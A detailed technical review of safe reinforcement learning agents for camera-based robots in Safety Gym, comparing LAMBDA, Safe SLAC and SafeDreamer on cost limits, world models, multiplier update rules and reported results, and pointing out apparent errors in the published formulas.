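LAMBDA finished under the cost limit on all six tasks. Its return divided by that of unconstrained PPO averaged 1.526, but the average is above 1 only because of DoggoGoal1, where the ratio was about 5.4. Unconstrained PPO probably made little progress with the four-legged robot on that task, which would make the denominator small. On the other five tasks, the ratio averaged about 0.75.

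CPO averaged about 0.98 on those five tasks, nearly the same as unconstrained PPO, because it broke the cost limit. LAMBDA therefore ranks higher under Safety Gym's ranking rule, despite its lower return. Giving up a quarter of the return for safety is plausible on tasks where the direct path to the goal often crosses a hazard. Still, 0.75 reflects LAMBDA's performance much better than 1.526 does.

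LAMBDA's result is more impressive because it learned from camera images, while the baselines used lidar. Lidar directly measures the distance to every nearby object, but a camera agent has to learn from pixels what a hazard looks like and how far away it is. The baselines also had five to ten times as many real steps on the five easier tasks, and at least fifty times as many on Doggo. However, they needed far less computation. LAMBDA takes about 12 million imagined steps per real episode, or around 12 billion over a run of one million real steps. The extra computation is worthwhile for a physical robot, where each real step takes time and a collision may break something. The benefit is much less clear in a simulator, and the published comparison counts only real steps.

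These are the scores that LAMBDA's own authors reported, and other groups have since run the agent themselves.

PointPush1 was the clear failure among the six tasks, as LAMBDA learned it only when the box was partly transparent. The lidar baselines did not have this difficulty because lidar detects the goal through the box.

Sampling more world models would probably not have helped on PointPush1, because all five sampled models get the same images and the box hides the goal in all of them. In principle, the RSSM's recurrent state could remember where the goal was before the box blocked the view. The test does not show whether this memory failed or the policy never learned to look around the box. Staying within the cost limit on PointPush1 means little, since an agent that isn't doing the task has little reason to enter hazards. The failure also lowers LAMBDA's five-task average of 0.75, so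 its return on the tasks it did learn was closer to PPO's than that average is.

### Cost during training

LAMBDA's final policies are safe by the benchmark's standard, but during training its cost rate exceeded the limit on five of the six tasks. On those tasks it was between 0.034 and 0.046, or 34 to 46 per 1,000 steps, against a limit of 25. Ray and colleagues argue for measuring safe exploration this way, counting all of the agent's actual experience and not only its behaviour in separate tests. In the 2024 follow-up by As and colleagues, on tasks with added obstacles, LAMBDA needed roughly 1.5 million steps to meet the limit.

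LAMBDA looks better on total harm than on its rate of harm because it learns in fewer steps. At these rates, a run of one to two million steps accumulates a cost of 34,000 to 92,000, while a model-free agent that stayed exactly at the limit for 10 million steps would accumulate 250,000.

LAMBDA's pessimism does not protect the agent at the start of training. The SWAG distribution is then fitted to the weights of a network that has seen very little data, so all the sampled models can be wrong about the same hazards. The multiplier grows only after the model has begun to predict cost, which it learns to do from collisions. LAMBDA also starts with random actions rather than a safe policy. Vignola and colleagues point out that no policy can be certified as safe without some prior assumption about the dynamics. Their own guarantee requires at least one policy that stays below the cost limit by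 some margin under every model that is plausible before learning starts.

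## Safe SLAC: a learned latent state without imagined rollouts

LAMBDA uses most of its computation for imagined rollouts, whereas Safe SLAC generates none. Hogewind and colleagues train a latent world model that predicts images, rewards and costs, but their agent uses it only to infer its current state from the images so far. The policy and the critics learn from recorded real steps, and the robot chooses actions without searching.

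Safe SLAC extends SLAC (stochastic latent actor-critic), an earlier agent that learns control from images but has no cost limit. Hogewind and colleagues added a cost prediction to SLAC's model, a cost critic alongside its reward critic, and a Lagrange multiplier to its policy objective.

### A latent state in two random parts

The RSSM keeps part of its state deterministic. In Safe SLAC both parts of the state $z_t=(z^1_t,z^2_t)$ are random:

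$$\begin{aligned}
z^1_{t+1}&\sim q(z^1_{t+1}\mid o_{t+1},z^2_t,a_t) &&\text{encoder}\\
z^1_{t+1}&\sim p(z^1_{t+1}\mid z^2_t,a_t) &&\text{dynamics predictor}\\
z^2_{t+1}&\sim p(z^2_{t+1}\mid z^1_{t+1},z^2_t,a_t) &&\text{second part, with or without an image}\\
\hat o_t&\sim p(\cdot\mid z_t),\qquad \hat r_t,\hat c_t\sim p(\cdot\mid z_t,a_t,z_{t+1}) &&\text{prediction heads}
\end{aligned}$$

At each real step the encoder combines the new image with the previous $z^2$ and the last action, and outputs a distribution over $z^1$. Another network then computes $z^2$ from $z^1$, the previous $z^2$ and the action. Images therefore enter the latent state through $z^1$, and $z^2$ carries information to the next step. In the PlaNet experiments, a model with a purely stochastic latent state had trouble remembering information across steps. Safe SLAC might share that weakness, but Hogewind and colleagues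 did not compare its model with an RSSM.

The model trains on stored sequences with the loss

$$\mathcal L=\mathbb{E}_q\sum_t\Big(-\ln p(o_{t+1}\mid z_{t+1})-\ln p(r_t\mid\cdot)-\ln p(c_t\mid\cdot)+\mathrm{KL}\big[q(z_{t+1}\mid o_{t+1},z_t,a_t)\,\|\,p(z_{t+1}\mid z_t,a_t)\big]\Big).$$

This loss is nearly the same as that of the Dreamer models, but it has a single KL term instead of two weighted ones. Both distributions in the KL use the same network for $z^2$, so the $z^2$ terms cancel and only the divergence over $z^1$ remains.

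Every prediction is Gaussian except the cost, for which Hogewind and colleagues follow LAMBDA and use a Bernoulli distribution, the distribution of a single yes-or-no event. If the head gives a probability $\rho$ that a step is unsafe, the cost term is

$$-\ln p(c_t\mid\cdot)=-c_t\ln\rho-(1-c_t)\ln(1-\rho).$$

A head that outputs $\rho=0.01$ loses about 4.6 when the step turns out unsafe and only 0.01 when it turns out safe.

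Like LAMBDA, Safe SLAC repeats each action for two simulator steps, and Hogewind and colleagues add up the two costs. A robot that spends both steps inside a hazard therefore records a cost of 2, which the model's Bernoulli cost distribution can't represent. Presumably the code treats any positive cost as 1 when it trains the model.

Hogewind and colleagues also had to reduce the weight of the image term. With Gaussian pixels, this term is the squared pixel error divided by twice the assumed noise variance, so raising the variance from 0.1 to 0.4, for example, makes pixel errors count a quarter as much against the reward and cost terms. The original SLAC worked best with a low variance in most environments, but a variance of 0.4 gave better results on Safety Gym. They link the improvement to how much the image changes from one step to the next. The extra relative weight on cost could also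 help the model retain small hazards, but they did not separate the two explanations.

The cost head serves only to force the latent state to retain whatever distinguishes a safe step from an unsafe one. The policy does not use $\hat c_t$, and the cost critic learns from the costs the simulator returned.

### Critics that learn from recorded steps

The rest of the agent is soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm that learns from stored experience whichever past policy produced it. Its critics estimate the value of an action in a state, $Q(z,a)$, whereas LAMBDA's estimate the value of a state alone. For a recorded step from $z_t$ to $z_{t+1}$, the current policy proposes a next action $a'$, and the critics move towards the targets

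$$\begin{aligned}
y_r&=r_t+\gamma\big(\bar Q_r(z_{t+1},a')-\alpha\ln\pi(a'\mid z_{t+1})\big),\\
y_c&=c_t+\gamma_c\,\bar Q_c(z_{t+1},a').
\end{aligned}$$

The bars mark slowly updated copies of the critics, which keep the targets from shifting too fast. The term with $\alpha$ is an entropy bonus, a reward for keeping the policy random. Soft actor-critic adjusts $\alpha$ during training to hold the randomness above a minimum. The cost target has no such bonus. The policy then minimises

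$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q,\;a\sim\pi}\big[\alpha\ln\pi(a\mid z)-Q_r(z,a)+\lambda_p\,Q_c(z,a)\big].$$

So the agent picks actions with high estimated reward and low estimated cost, and $\lambda_p$ sets the exchange rate.

Under a limit on average cost, a deterministic policy can be worse than a random one, so randomness is useful here for more than exploration. Suppose a robot has only two routes, a risky one that returns 20 at a cost of 50 and a cautious one that returns 10 at no cost. If the limit is 25, a deterministic policy has to take the cautious route every time. A policy that chooses each route half the time returns 15 on average, at an average cost of exactly 25.

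Because Safe SLAC doesn't use imagined rollouts, errors can't accumulate over fifteen predicted steps, and the policy can't learn to exploit rollout errors that make its actions look better than they are. But Safe SLAC can only replay a recorded collision, not simulate what would have happened if the robot had acted differently. Suppose the robot once turned left beside a vase and hit it. LAMBDA can start a rollout from the moment before and simulate a right turn. Safe SLAC has to rely on the critic's estimate for turning right, which comes from whatever similar moments are in the stored data.

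Safe SLAC also has no estimate of epistemic uncertainty. It trains one model and one cost critic, and does not measure how much either would change with different data. The randomness of the latent state represents chance and what the camera leaves out. Soft actor-critic trains two reward critics, but normally to reduce overestimation of reward by using the lower of their estimates. Safe SLAC does not use their disagreement to make the robot more careful, and the entropy bonus spreads the robot's actions regardless of how much data the agent has on the situation.

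Training starts with 60,000 environment steps (60 episodes) of random actions, chosen without regard to cost. The model then trains alone for 30,000 updates before the policy starts choosing actions. Hogewind and colleagues report the return and cost return of their test episodes but no cost rate, so their results do not show how much harm the agent did while learning.

### Why the multiplier uses real episode costs

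Hogewind and colleagues found that the cost critic was too biased to use for setting $\lambda_p$. They tried an easy method from earlier work with fully observed states, which averages the critic's estimates over stored states, compares the result with the limit, and raises or lowers the weight. The bias prevented the agent from learning safe policies, and standard remedies for biased critics did not fix the problem.

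They attribute the bias to how little the camera reveals, the use of old experience, and one-step targets. With one-step targets, $\gamma_c=0.995$ and a cost spread evenly over time, the recorded cost supplies only 0.5% of the target, and the critic's own estimate supplies the rest. (For LAMBDA, the predicted costs made up about 5%.) If the critic is wrong by the same amount everywhere, replacing every estimate with its target removes 0.5% of the error, so halving the error takes about 138 such rounds.

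Hogewind and colleagues do not say whether the critic's estimates were too high or too low. The result suggests they were too low, at least in the runs that ended unsafe, because overestimates would make the agent timid. If a policy costs 40 per episode against a limit of 25, but the critic's average, converted to the same scale, is 24, then with a step size of 0.01 the multiplier falls by 0.01 when it should rise by 0.15. The agent then keeps crossing hazards while the penalty shrinks. Policy training also tends to push the error downwards, because it looks for actions with a low $Q_c$ and so favours those whose cost the critic underestimates.

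Safe SLAC therefore measures cost directly. It updates the multiplier by the ordinary rule with step size $\eta$, but uses the undiscounted cost of the real training episode, $\sum_t c_t$, in place of the estimate $J_c$.

The cost critic affects the policy only through the slope of $Q_c$ with respect to the action, so many of its errors are harmless. If it underestimates cost by the same amount for every action, the slope doesn't change. If its estimates are half the true value, the penalty is half as strong, so real costs stay above 25 and the multiplier rises until it makes up the difference. The rule also avoids converting a discounted estimate to the scale of the limit, a step that As and colleagues left unexplained for LAMBDA.

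Errors in how the critic ranks actions remain. If the latent state omits vases, for example, the critic can't rank actions that avoid them above actions that hit them. The multiplier then keeps rising, and the agent stays further and further away from the hazards it can recognise while still hitting vases.

Measured costs have their own drawbacks. Each episode gives one noisy cost measurement that depends heavily on the layout, so $\eta$ has to be small. The weight also rises only after the robot has actually exceeded the limit, while LAMBDA's weight can rise in response to imagined collisions.

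Miranda and Bernardino ran into the same instability in *Distributional Safety Critic for Stochastic Latent Actor-Critic*. They kept Safe SLAC's latent model but replaced its cost critic with one that estimates the whole distribution of future cost, so that they could penalise the worst outcomes and not just the average. When they set the multiplier from stored data, training became unstable and often produced unsafe policies, so they too switched to real episode costs. This meant they could not use the risk-averse rule they had planned, which set the multiplier from the critic's estimate of the worst outcomes.

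Their agent did well on PointGoal1 and CarGoal1. On PointGoal2 it earned only about 1% of unconstrained PPO's return and still ended slightly over the limit. On DoggoGoal1 it was safe but earned much less than Safe SLAC. Miranda and Bernardino suspect that the critic came to overestimate cost, possibly because the multiplier uses fresh data and the cost term in the policy objective uses old data. They did not test this, and it can't be the full explanation, since Safe SLAC mixes fresh and old data in the same way. The new critic must also have contributed.

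### Two slips for anyone rebuilding the agent

Hogewind and colleagues print the multiplier's loss, which the agent minimises, as the expectation of $\lambda_p\sum_t c_t-d$. Because the limit $d$ is outside the product, the derivative with respect to $\lambda_p$ is the episode's cost, which is never negative. Minimising this loss would lower the multiplier after every unsafe episode. The behaviour they describe needs $-\lambda_p\big(\sum_t c_t-d\big)$, and OmniSafe, an open-source library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, uses this form. Miranda and Bernardino print the same faulty formula.

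The learning rate $\eta$ is also unclear. Hogewind and colleagues give the default as $2\times10^{-6}$ in their text and $2\times10^{-4}$ in the appendix table. The effect of this 100-fold difference depends on how often the update runs. Suppose that, in a run of one million steps, every episode has a cost of 40, so the excess is 15. With two steps per action, the run contains 500,000 decisions in 1,000 episodes.

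| Learning rate | Total rise, one update per decision | Total rise, one update per episode |
|---|---|---|
| $2\times10^{-6}$ | 15 | 0.03 |
| $2\times10^{-4}$ | 1,500 | 3 |

Only 15 and 3 look like workable weights, so the smaller rate makes sense with an update at every decision and the larger with one per episode. The published algorithm updates inside the loop over environment steps, which supports $2\times10^{-6}$. The DoggoGoal1 experiment also supports the smaller rate. Hogewind and colleagues changed the default to $6\times10^{-6}$ there to make the agent react more strongly to cost, but this would have been a decrease if the default were $2\times10^{-4}$. The configuration file in their released code contains the default settings and is a safer guide than the table.

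### Results on the six tasks

Hogewind and colleagues tested Safe SLAC on the SG6 tasks with three random seeds per task and a limit of 25, averaging ten test episodes at each evaluation. On most tasks the agent settled on a safe policy with a return comparable to or higher than LAMBDA's.

DoggoGoal1 was the only task where Safe SLAC's cost ended over the limit, though only slightly, and its return there was far above that of the other agents. Tripling the multiplier's learning rate made the policy considerably safer but lowered its return. The multiplier was probably still too small when training ended, though changing one setting on one task can't rule out other causes. The agent needed tuning for this task, and on a physical robot that would become clear only after the robot had broken the limit.

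PointPush1 was the exception on reward. The policy was safe but, like LAMBDA's, hardly learned to push the box. Hogewind and colleagues also attribute this to the blocked view, citing the better scores of agents with lidar. This is weaker evidence than the transparent-box experiment by As and colleagues, because the lidar agents also differ in algorithm and training time. Safe SLAC has no imagined rollouts or sampled models, so neither can explain why both agents fail.

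The original SLAC feeds its policy a short window of recent images and actions. Hogewind and colleagues fed the policy the latent state instead and compared the two versions on PointGoal2. Both ended up safe, but the latent-state version had the higher return. This fits the idea that a running state can retain a hazard or a goal that left the picture before the window began. The test covers only one task, and training does not fully exploit the longer memory because the agent infers the latent state from short stored sequences during updates. The policy therefore trains on states based on less history than the ones it receives when acting.

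### The case against LAMBDA's pessimism

Hogewind and colleagues argue that LAMBDA's pessimism lowers its reward. LAMBDA judges a policy by the worst of five sampled costs, so its final policy's cost tends to stay well below the limit. A policy whose cost reached the limit might reach more goals and still satisfy the constraint.

The two multiplier rules support the first half of this argument. While the cost limit constrains the agent, Safe SLAC's multiplier settles only when the real cost averages 25. LAMBDA's multiplier settles when the pessimistic cost estimate reaches 25, so if that estimate is 10 too high, the real cost settles at about 15.

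For the second half, Hogewind and colleagues cite results on PointGoal2. After one million steps, Safe SLAC's return was slightly below LAMBDA's. Safe SLAC caught up after about 40% more steps and was still improving at two million, whereas LAMBDA's learning curve had levelled off before one million. They conclude that Safe SLAC kept improving because it used more of the allowed cost.

This evidence can't isolate the effect of pessimism because the agents also differ in their latent models, their critics, the entropy bonus, and whether the policy trains on real or imagined steps. LAMBDA's run also stopped at one million steps, and its flat curve might not have stayed flat. Safe SLAC's higher return on one task matches the argument's prediction, but any of these differences could also have produced it.

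LAMBDA's own results are a better test, because As and colleagues report its final cost on each task and also trained a version with no cost term. If that version gets no higher return than LAMBDA, leaving part of the cost limit unused probably didn't reduce LAMBDA's return.

| Task | LAMBDA's final cost | Share of the limit used | Return without the cost term |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 11.2 | 45% | about the same |
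| PointGoal2 | 9.1 | 36% | probably higher |
| CarGoal1 | 23.1 | 92% | about the same |
| PointPush1 | 21.4 | 86% | both versions fail |
| PointButton1 | 21.7 | 87% | about the same |
| DoggoGoal1 | 11.4 | 46% | probably higher |

LAMBDA left more than half the cost limit unused on only three of the six tasks. On one of these, PointGoal1, removing the cost term did not raise the return, so there was little reward to recover. That leaves PointGoal2 and DoggoGoal1 as the tasks where the argument by Hogewind and colleagues is most likely to be right, and they chose one of these two. The case is uncertain even on PointGoal2, because As and colleagues call the returns with and without the cost term similar in their main text but list the task as an exception in the appendix.

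Besides pessimism, another possible reason for the low costs on those tasks is that LAMBDA's cost classifier gives unsafe steps extra weight, which also inflates its estimates. Hogewind and colleagues describe no such weighting in Safe SLAC. When As and colleagues replaced the optimistic and pessimistic maxima with averages, the agent generally performed worse and was less safe. That change also removed the optimism about reward, so it doesn't isolate the effect of pessimism.

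A direct test would change only the cost limit LAMBDA trains against, raising it until the measured cost reaches the allowed 25. If LAMBDA's return then rose on PointGoal2 and DoggoGoal1, staying below 25 had been reducing its reward. Hogewind and colleagues did not run this test. It would also show how precisely a designer can control the measured cost, which matters because an agent trained to reach exactly 25 has no margin for error. On DoggoGoal1, Safe SLAC earned the highest return in the comparison but exceeded the cost limit.

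## SafeDreamer: planning with a cost limit inside one world model

LAMBDA and Safe SLAC both train against a limit of 25 unsafe steps per episode. Huang and colleagues wanted almost no unsafe steps, so they set SafeDreamer's limit at 2. They argue that when the limit is close to zero, earlier agents either exceed it or stay within it without completing the task. The robot starts each Safety-Gymnasium episode in a safe place, so it could avoid every unsafe step by staying there. The difficulty is reaching goals safely.

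Unlike Safe SLAC, SafeDreamer uses imagined rollouts. Its three variants all use the same kind of world model. OSRP (online safety-reward planning) searches for a safe and rewarding action sequence at every decision. OSRP-Lag adds a Lagrange multiplier to that search. BSRP-Lag (background safety-reward planning) uses the model only in training, to teach a policy that then acts without searching.

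### The third Dreamer with a cost head

SafeDreamer's world model is the recurrent state-space model (RSSM) from DreamerV3 with an added head that predicts cost. Its stochastic state consists of 48 discrete variables with 48 possible values each. Each decision lasts four simulator steps, so an episode of 1,000 steps contains 250 decisions, and a 15-decision rollout covers 60 steps.

Huang and colleagues added a rear camera to the robot's forward one to give the planner more information. The rear camera removes some of the uncertainty about what lies outside the forward view. It also makes the tasks easier than the forward-view versions on which As and colleagues first tested LAMBDA.

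A cost critic is hard to train here because most states have a future cost near zero and a few have a large one. SafeDreamer handles this the way the third Dreamer handles rewards. It first compresses each target $x$ with

$$\mathrm{symlog}(x)=\mathrm{sign}(x)\,\ln(|x|+1),$$

and then has the critic output probabilities over a row of fixed bins instead of a single number. The training target splits its weight between the two nearest bins. With bins one unit apart, for example, a future cost of 3 becomes $\ln 4\approx1.39$, so the target puts 61% on the bin at 1 and 39% on the bin at 2. Averaging the bins and undoing the logarithm gives 3 again. Rare large costs then can't dominate training as they would with a squared error.

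### Searching for action sequences under a limit

PlaNet's cross-entropy planner ranks action sequences by reward alone. To add a cost limit, OSRP uses the constrained cross-entropy method from *Constrained Cross-Entropy Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wen and Topcu, 2018). If too few candidate sequences satisfy the limit, the method selects those with the lowest cost. Otherwise, it selects those with the highest reward among the candidates that satisfy the limit. The search can therefore start from a distribution in which every candidate is unsafe.

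Wen and Topcu sampled candidate policies, not action sequences. They proved that their algorithm converges under certain conditions, but only in the limit of many iterations, so the proof doesn't cover a short search inside a learned model. Reviewers for NIPS, which published the paper, noted that it tested the method on only one task. *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2021) applied the same two rules to action sequences in a learned model before SafeDreamer did.

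At each decision, OSRP goes through the following steps.

1. Set up a normal distribution for each of the next 15 actions.
2. Draw 500 action sequences and run each through the world model from the current latent state.
3. Estimate the reward of each sequence with TD($\lambda$), including the reward critic's value for the final state, and estimate its cost.
4. Rank the sequences and keep the best $k$.
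5. Set the mean and spread of each normal distribution to those of the sequences kept, and return to step 2, for six rounds in all.
6. Draw a sequence from the final distributions and execute its first action.

OSRP uses 3,000 imagined rollouts, or 45,000 imagined steps, for each decision. That comes to about 11 million steps per episode, close to LAMBDA's 12 million. But OSRP has to generate these steps for as long as the robot operates, whereas LAMBDA generates them only during training.

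The cost estimate in step 3 scales up the predicted cost of the rollout to a whole episode. With horizon $H$, episode length $L$ and limit $b$, a sequence counts as safe if

$$\frac{L}{H}\sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{\,t-1}\,\hat c_t\;<\;b .$$

Suppose the search needs at least 50 safe sequences and keeps the best 50 (the table of settings gives neither number). In the first round, only 20 of the 500 sequences pass the test, so the planner ranks all 500 by predicted cost and keeps 50, including 30 that failed. In the second round, the new sequences are safer and 180 pass. The planner drops the other 320 and ranks the 180 by reward.

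If every sequence fails the test in every round, OSRP still acts, heading for the lowest-cost option it found. It also never checks the sequence it finally draws. If half of the kept sequences steer left around a vase and half steer right, their average hits the vase. Later rounds usually settle on one side, but the algorithm doesn't guarantee this.

Huang and colleagues left the cost critic out of the safety test to avoid its errors. Hogewind and colleagues had found the same kind of critic too biased to set Safe SLAC's multiplier. The reward estimate includes the reward critic, which predicts reward far beyond the rollout, while the cost estimate stops after 15 decisions. OSRP can therefore steer towards a distant goal through hazards that lie just past the end of the rollout.

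Huang and colleagues also ran the constrained search in the real simulator, without critics, using 150 sequences, a 15-step horizon and six rounds. In an earlier version of their paper, this planner reached nearly zero cost and a high reward on PointGoal1, but struggled to stay safe on PointButton1, where gremlins move around. Model errors can't explain that difficulty, because the planner didn't use a learned model. Huang and colleagues blame the short horizon and the missing cost critic, though 150 sequences may also have been too few.

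### What a limit of 2 allows, and why zero fails

If we ignore the discount, the test allows a total cost of up to $bH/L$ in a 15-step rollout. The paper calls $L$ the episode length, which could mean 1,000 simulator steps or 250 decisions.

| Cost limit $b$ | Allowed cost if $L=1000$ | Allowed cost if $L=250$ |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.375 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.015 | 0.06 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

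At a limit of 2, a sequence with a single certain collision fails by a wide margin on either reading. In effect, the model must predict almost no chance of an unsafe step in the next 15 decisions. This is much stricter than the CMDP constraint, which lets an agent incur its allowed cost at any time in the episode. A robot that crosses one hazard for two steps and is otherwise safe meets an episode limit of 2, but every plan that includes the crossing fails the test in OSRP.

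The cost head rarely outputs exactly zero, even where the robot is safe. If it outputs 0.001 per decision on open floor, a 15-step rollout has a predicted cost of 0.015, which scales up to an episode cost of 1 with $L=1000$. This passes at a limit of 2 but not at a limit of 1 or 0. Once the cost head's background output alone reaches the limit, no sequence passes, so at every decision the planner uses the first ranking rule, which picks the sequence with the lowest predicted cost and ignores reward. The robot then never learns the task.

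Huang and colleagues give this explanation for choosing a limit of 2. In the earlier version of the paper, they report that both online variants struggled to converge at limits of 1 or below. If background output explains both findings, it must have been roughly 0.001 to 0.002 per decision with $L=1000$, or 0.004 to 0.008 with $L=250$. That is a small error for a neural network, but it was enough to stop the search.

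Two other results fit the explanation. In tasks with low-dimensional sensor input rather than images, SafeDreamer calculates cost from the reconstructed sensor readings instead of using the cost head, and its planner works with a limit of zero. BSRP-Lag also works with a limit of zero on some camera tasks, although it needs more data. It uses cost as a penalty, so a small constant error shifts the penalty but doesn't rule out every option.

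The printed test requires the cost to be strictly below the limit, so when the limit is zero, even a correct prediction of zero cost would fail. The low-dimensional version does run with a limit of zero, so the code presumably accepts equality.

### OSRP-Lag: a multiplier in the ranking

OSRP-Lag changes only the second ranking rule. When enough sequences pass the safety test, it ranks them by $J_r-\lambda_p J_c$ instead of $J_r$. $J_c$ is the TD($\lambda$) estimate of cost, which includes the cost critic, so a sequence that is safe for 15 decisions but ends in a cluttered corner gets a lower score.

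The critic supplies most of this estimate. With SafeDreamer's discount of 0.997 and a cost spread evenly over time, the predicted costs within the rollout make up only about 3% of it. In the online variants, the critic also learns from the imagined behaviour of a policy that SafeDreamer trains only to maximise reward and randomness. It therefore estimates the cost of following that policy after the rollout, even though the planner will be in control and will avoid hazards. The estimates are probably too high, so OSRP-Lag will probably be more cautious than its task requires.

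A PID controller sets the multiplier $\lambda_p$. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) brought this method to safe reinforcement learning in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* to address a weakness of the ordinary update. That update adds up past violations, so the multiplier keeps growing while the cost is over the limit and peaks only once the cost has come back down. By then the penalty is too strong, so the cost drops well below the limit, the multiplier shrinks, and the cost climbs again. Control engineers know this oscillation from controllers that use only an integral, a running sum of errors.

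Stooke and colleagues added two terms. After each measurement of the cost $J_c$ against the limit $d$, they compute

$$\begin{aligned}
\Delta&=J_c-d, &\quad \partial&=\max(0,\;J_c-J_c^{\text{prev}}),\\
I&\leftarrow\max(0,\;I+\Delta), &\quad \lambda_p&=\max(0,\;K_P\Delta+K_I I+K_D\partial).
\end{aligned}$$

The proportional term $K_P\Delta$ reacts immediately to the current violation. The derivative term $K_D\partial$ reacts when the cost is rising, even if it is still below the limit, but not when the cost is falling. Setting $K_P=K_D=0$ leaves the ordinary update. In experiments with the four-legged Doggo robot, the proportional term damped the swings in cost, and the derivative term prevented the first overshoot.

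By contrast, *Saute RL* (2022) reports no significant difference between a PID multiplier and an ordinary one, even after considerable tuning. On its Car Goal task, the mean cost was 13.7 with the PID multiplier, 16.7 with the ordinary one, and 19.9 for the unconstrained agent.

Huang and colleagues write that they follow Stooke and colleagues, but the algorithm they print differs in the integral:

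$$I\leftarrow\max(0,\;I+\partial)\qquad\text{in place of}\qquad I\leftarrow\max(0,\;I+\Delta).$$

This sum adds up every rise in cost from one episode to the next. Since $\partial$ is never negative, the sum never decreases, however safe the agent becomes. Suppose the first episode has a cost of 30 and every later episode has a cost of zero. SafeDreamer sets $K_P=0.1$, $K_I=K_D=0.01$ and $d=2$, and caps the multiplier at 0.1.

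| Episode | Cost | $\lambda_p$, Stooke and colleagues | $\lambda_p$, as printed for SafeDreamer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |

In the printed version, the multiplier stays at its cap of 0.1 once the rises in cost add up to 30, whatever the agent does, because the proportional term can't fall below $-0.2$. An untrained robot probably reaches that total within a few episodes. After that, OSRP-Lag would be using a fixed penalty, which the multiplier is supposed to replace.

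This may be an error in the paper that the code doesn't share. However, the command that Huang and colleagues give for testing a trained OSRP-Lag agent sets the multiplier to 0.1, which is the cap. Under the rule by Stooke and colleagues, an agent with nearly zero cost would end up with a multiplier of zero. This is weak evidence that the code has the same error, so anyone reusing the agent should check the update line itself.

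SafeDreamer's controller, like Safe SLAC's, takes the cost of one episode at a time, so its input may also be noisy. Stooke and colleagues smoothed the proportional and derivative terms to reduce noise, and OmniSafe has settings to do the same. The algorithm printed in the SafeDreamer paper does not include this smoothing.

### BSRP-Lag: a safe policy without search

Huang and colleagues built BSRP-Lag because online search is too slow for some real-time uses. It trains a policy on 15-step imagined rollouts, with an entropy bonus and the same augmented Lagrangian as LAMBDA.

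BSRP-Lag's penalty compares an estimate of cost with a limit of 2, but the way it computes the estimate makes the real limit much tighter. It estimates the discounted future cost from each of 15 imagined states and adds the estimates together. Huang and colleagues first averaged them, then found that adding them brought the policy closer to zero cost. If the critic is accurate and the cost is spread evenly, a policy with a cost of $c$ per decision has a discounted future cost of about $333c$ at a discount of 0.997. An average of 2 then corresponds to a cost of about 1.5 per episode, and a sum of 2 to only 0.1. The limit of 2 is therefore not comparable with a limit of 2 on measured episode cost, and its strictness may explain much of BSRP-Lag's near-zero cost.

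The paper is unclear about the penalty factor $\mu$, which sets how fast the multiplier moves. The table of settings appears to start $\mu$ at $10^{-6}$, but the printed update rule, $\mu\leftarrow\max\big(\mu(1+\nu),1\big)$, would raise it to 1 at the first update. Replacing the maximum with a minimum would fit the starting value and make the multiplier move a million times more slowly at first.

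### One world model and no measure of its ignorance

SafeDreamer trains a single world model and does not estimate epistemic uncertainty. If the model is wrong about a kind of hazard, the agent cannot detect the mistake until the robot runs into such a hazard.

Planning can make such mistakes more common among the selected sequences than among the model's predictions. Suppose 400 of 500 sampled sequences cross a hazard that blocks the direct way to the goal, and the model fails to predict a cost for 5% of those 400. These 20 pass the safety test along with the 100 safe sequences, and they earn the most reward because they take the direct way. If the planner keeps the top 50 sequences and samples the next round around them, 40% of the kept sequences cross the hazard, although the model was wrong about only 5% of the crossings.

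A planner could guard against this by checking several models. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Constrained Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Robust Cross-Entropy Method*, trained an ensemble of models and made the search account for the ensemble's uncertainty. In Safety Gym, their agent learned the tasks with far fewer violations than the baselines. SafeDreamer's planner belongs to the same family but doesn't have this protection.

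SafeDreamer relies on accurate predictions instead. Huang and colleagues show examples in which the model is given 25 frames and predicts the next 45 from the actions alone, three times the planning horizon. The examples look convincing, but they don't measure how often the cost predictions are right. The low limit also gives some margin for error. If the model underestimates cost by half, an agent trained to a limit of 2 ends up at 4, still well below a limit of 25. But the low limit doesn't help with a hazard that the model fails to predict, because the predicted cost is then zero.

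The third safeguard is adjusting the multiplier based on real costs, which only OSRP-Lag does. Its controller raises the multiplier after an episode whose real cost exceeds the limit. BSRP-Lag updates its multiplier from imagined costs, so the multiplier is too low if the model underestimates cost. Plain OSRP has no multiplier. All three variants add each real episode to the stored data, so a collision eventually improves the model. OSRP-Lag reacts sooner if its multiplier can still increase.

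### What the ablations show about the world model

Huang and colleagues tested four changes to the agent, mostly in its BSRP-Lag form. The clearest result came from removing the reconstruction loss, which trains the model to redraw the camera image. On PointGoal1, the reward then rose more slowly and the cost did not fall at all, so the agent could still learn to reach goals but not to avoid hazards. This is consistent with the image loss keeping information about hazards in the latent state. The cost loss should do that too, but unsafe steps are rare and probably give too little signal by themselves.

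On PointGoal2, a larger random state $z_t$ led to a larger drop in cost. This task has the densest layout of the five, so a small state may be unable to represent every hazard in view. The two results suggest that SafeDreamer's safety depends mainly on how well the model represents the scene.

Giving unsafe steps more weight in the cost loss tended to lower the cost on PointGoal1 and PointGoal2. Huang and colleagues suggest that this makes up for the rarity of unsafe steps and speeds up learning, and they advise tuning the weight for each environment. But the weight also inflates the cost predictions, as in LAMBDA, so the agent may be safer because it overestimates danger. The experiment doesn't separate this effect from better learning. In the online variants, this inflation would also raise the cost head's background output and could push it over the test's small allowance.

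The fourth ablation varied the cost limit for BSRP-Lag over 8 million steps on PointGoal1 and 4 million on PointGoal2. A lower limit brought the cost closer to zero on both tasks. It also tended to lower the reward on PointGoal1, even though that is the easiest task.

### Where each variant does best

The three variants did best on different tasks. On PointButton1, OSRP earned more reward than BSRP-Lag. Huang and colleagues suggest that searching at every decision lets the agent predict where the gremlins will move and react to them. Another possibility is that BSRP-Lag enforces a much tighter limit in practice, which would reduce its reward wherever hazards are hard to avoid.

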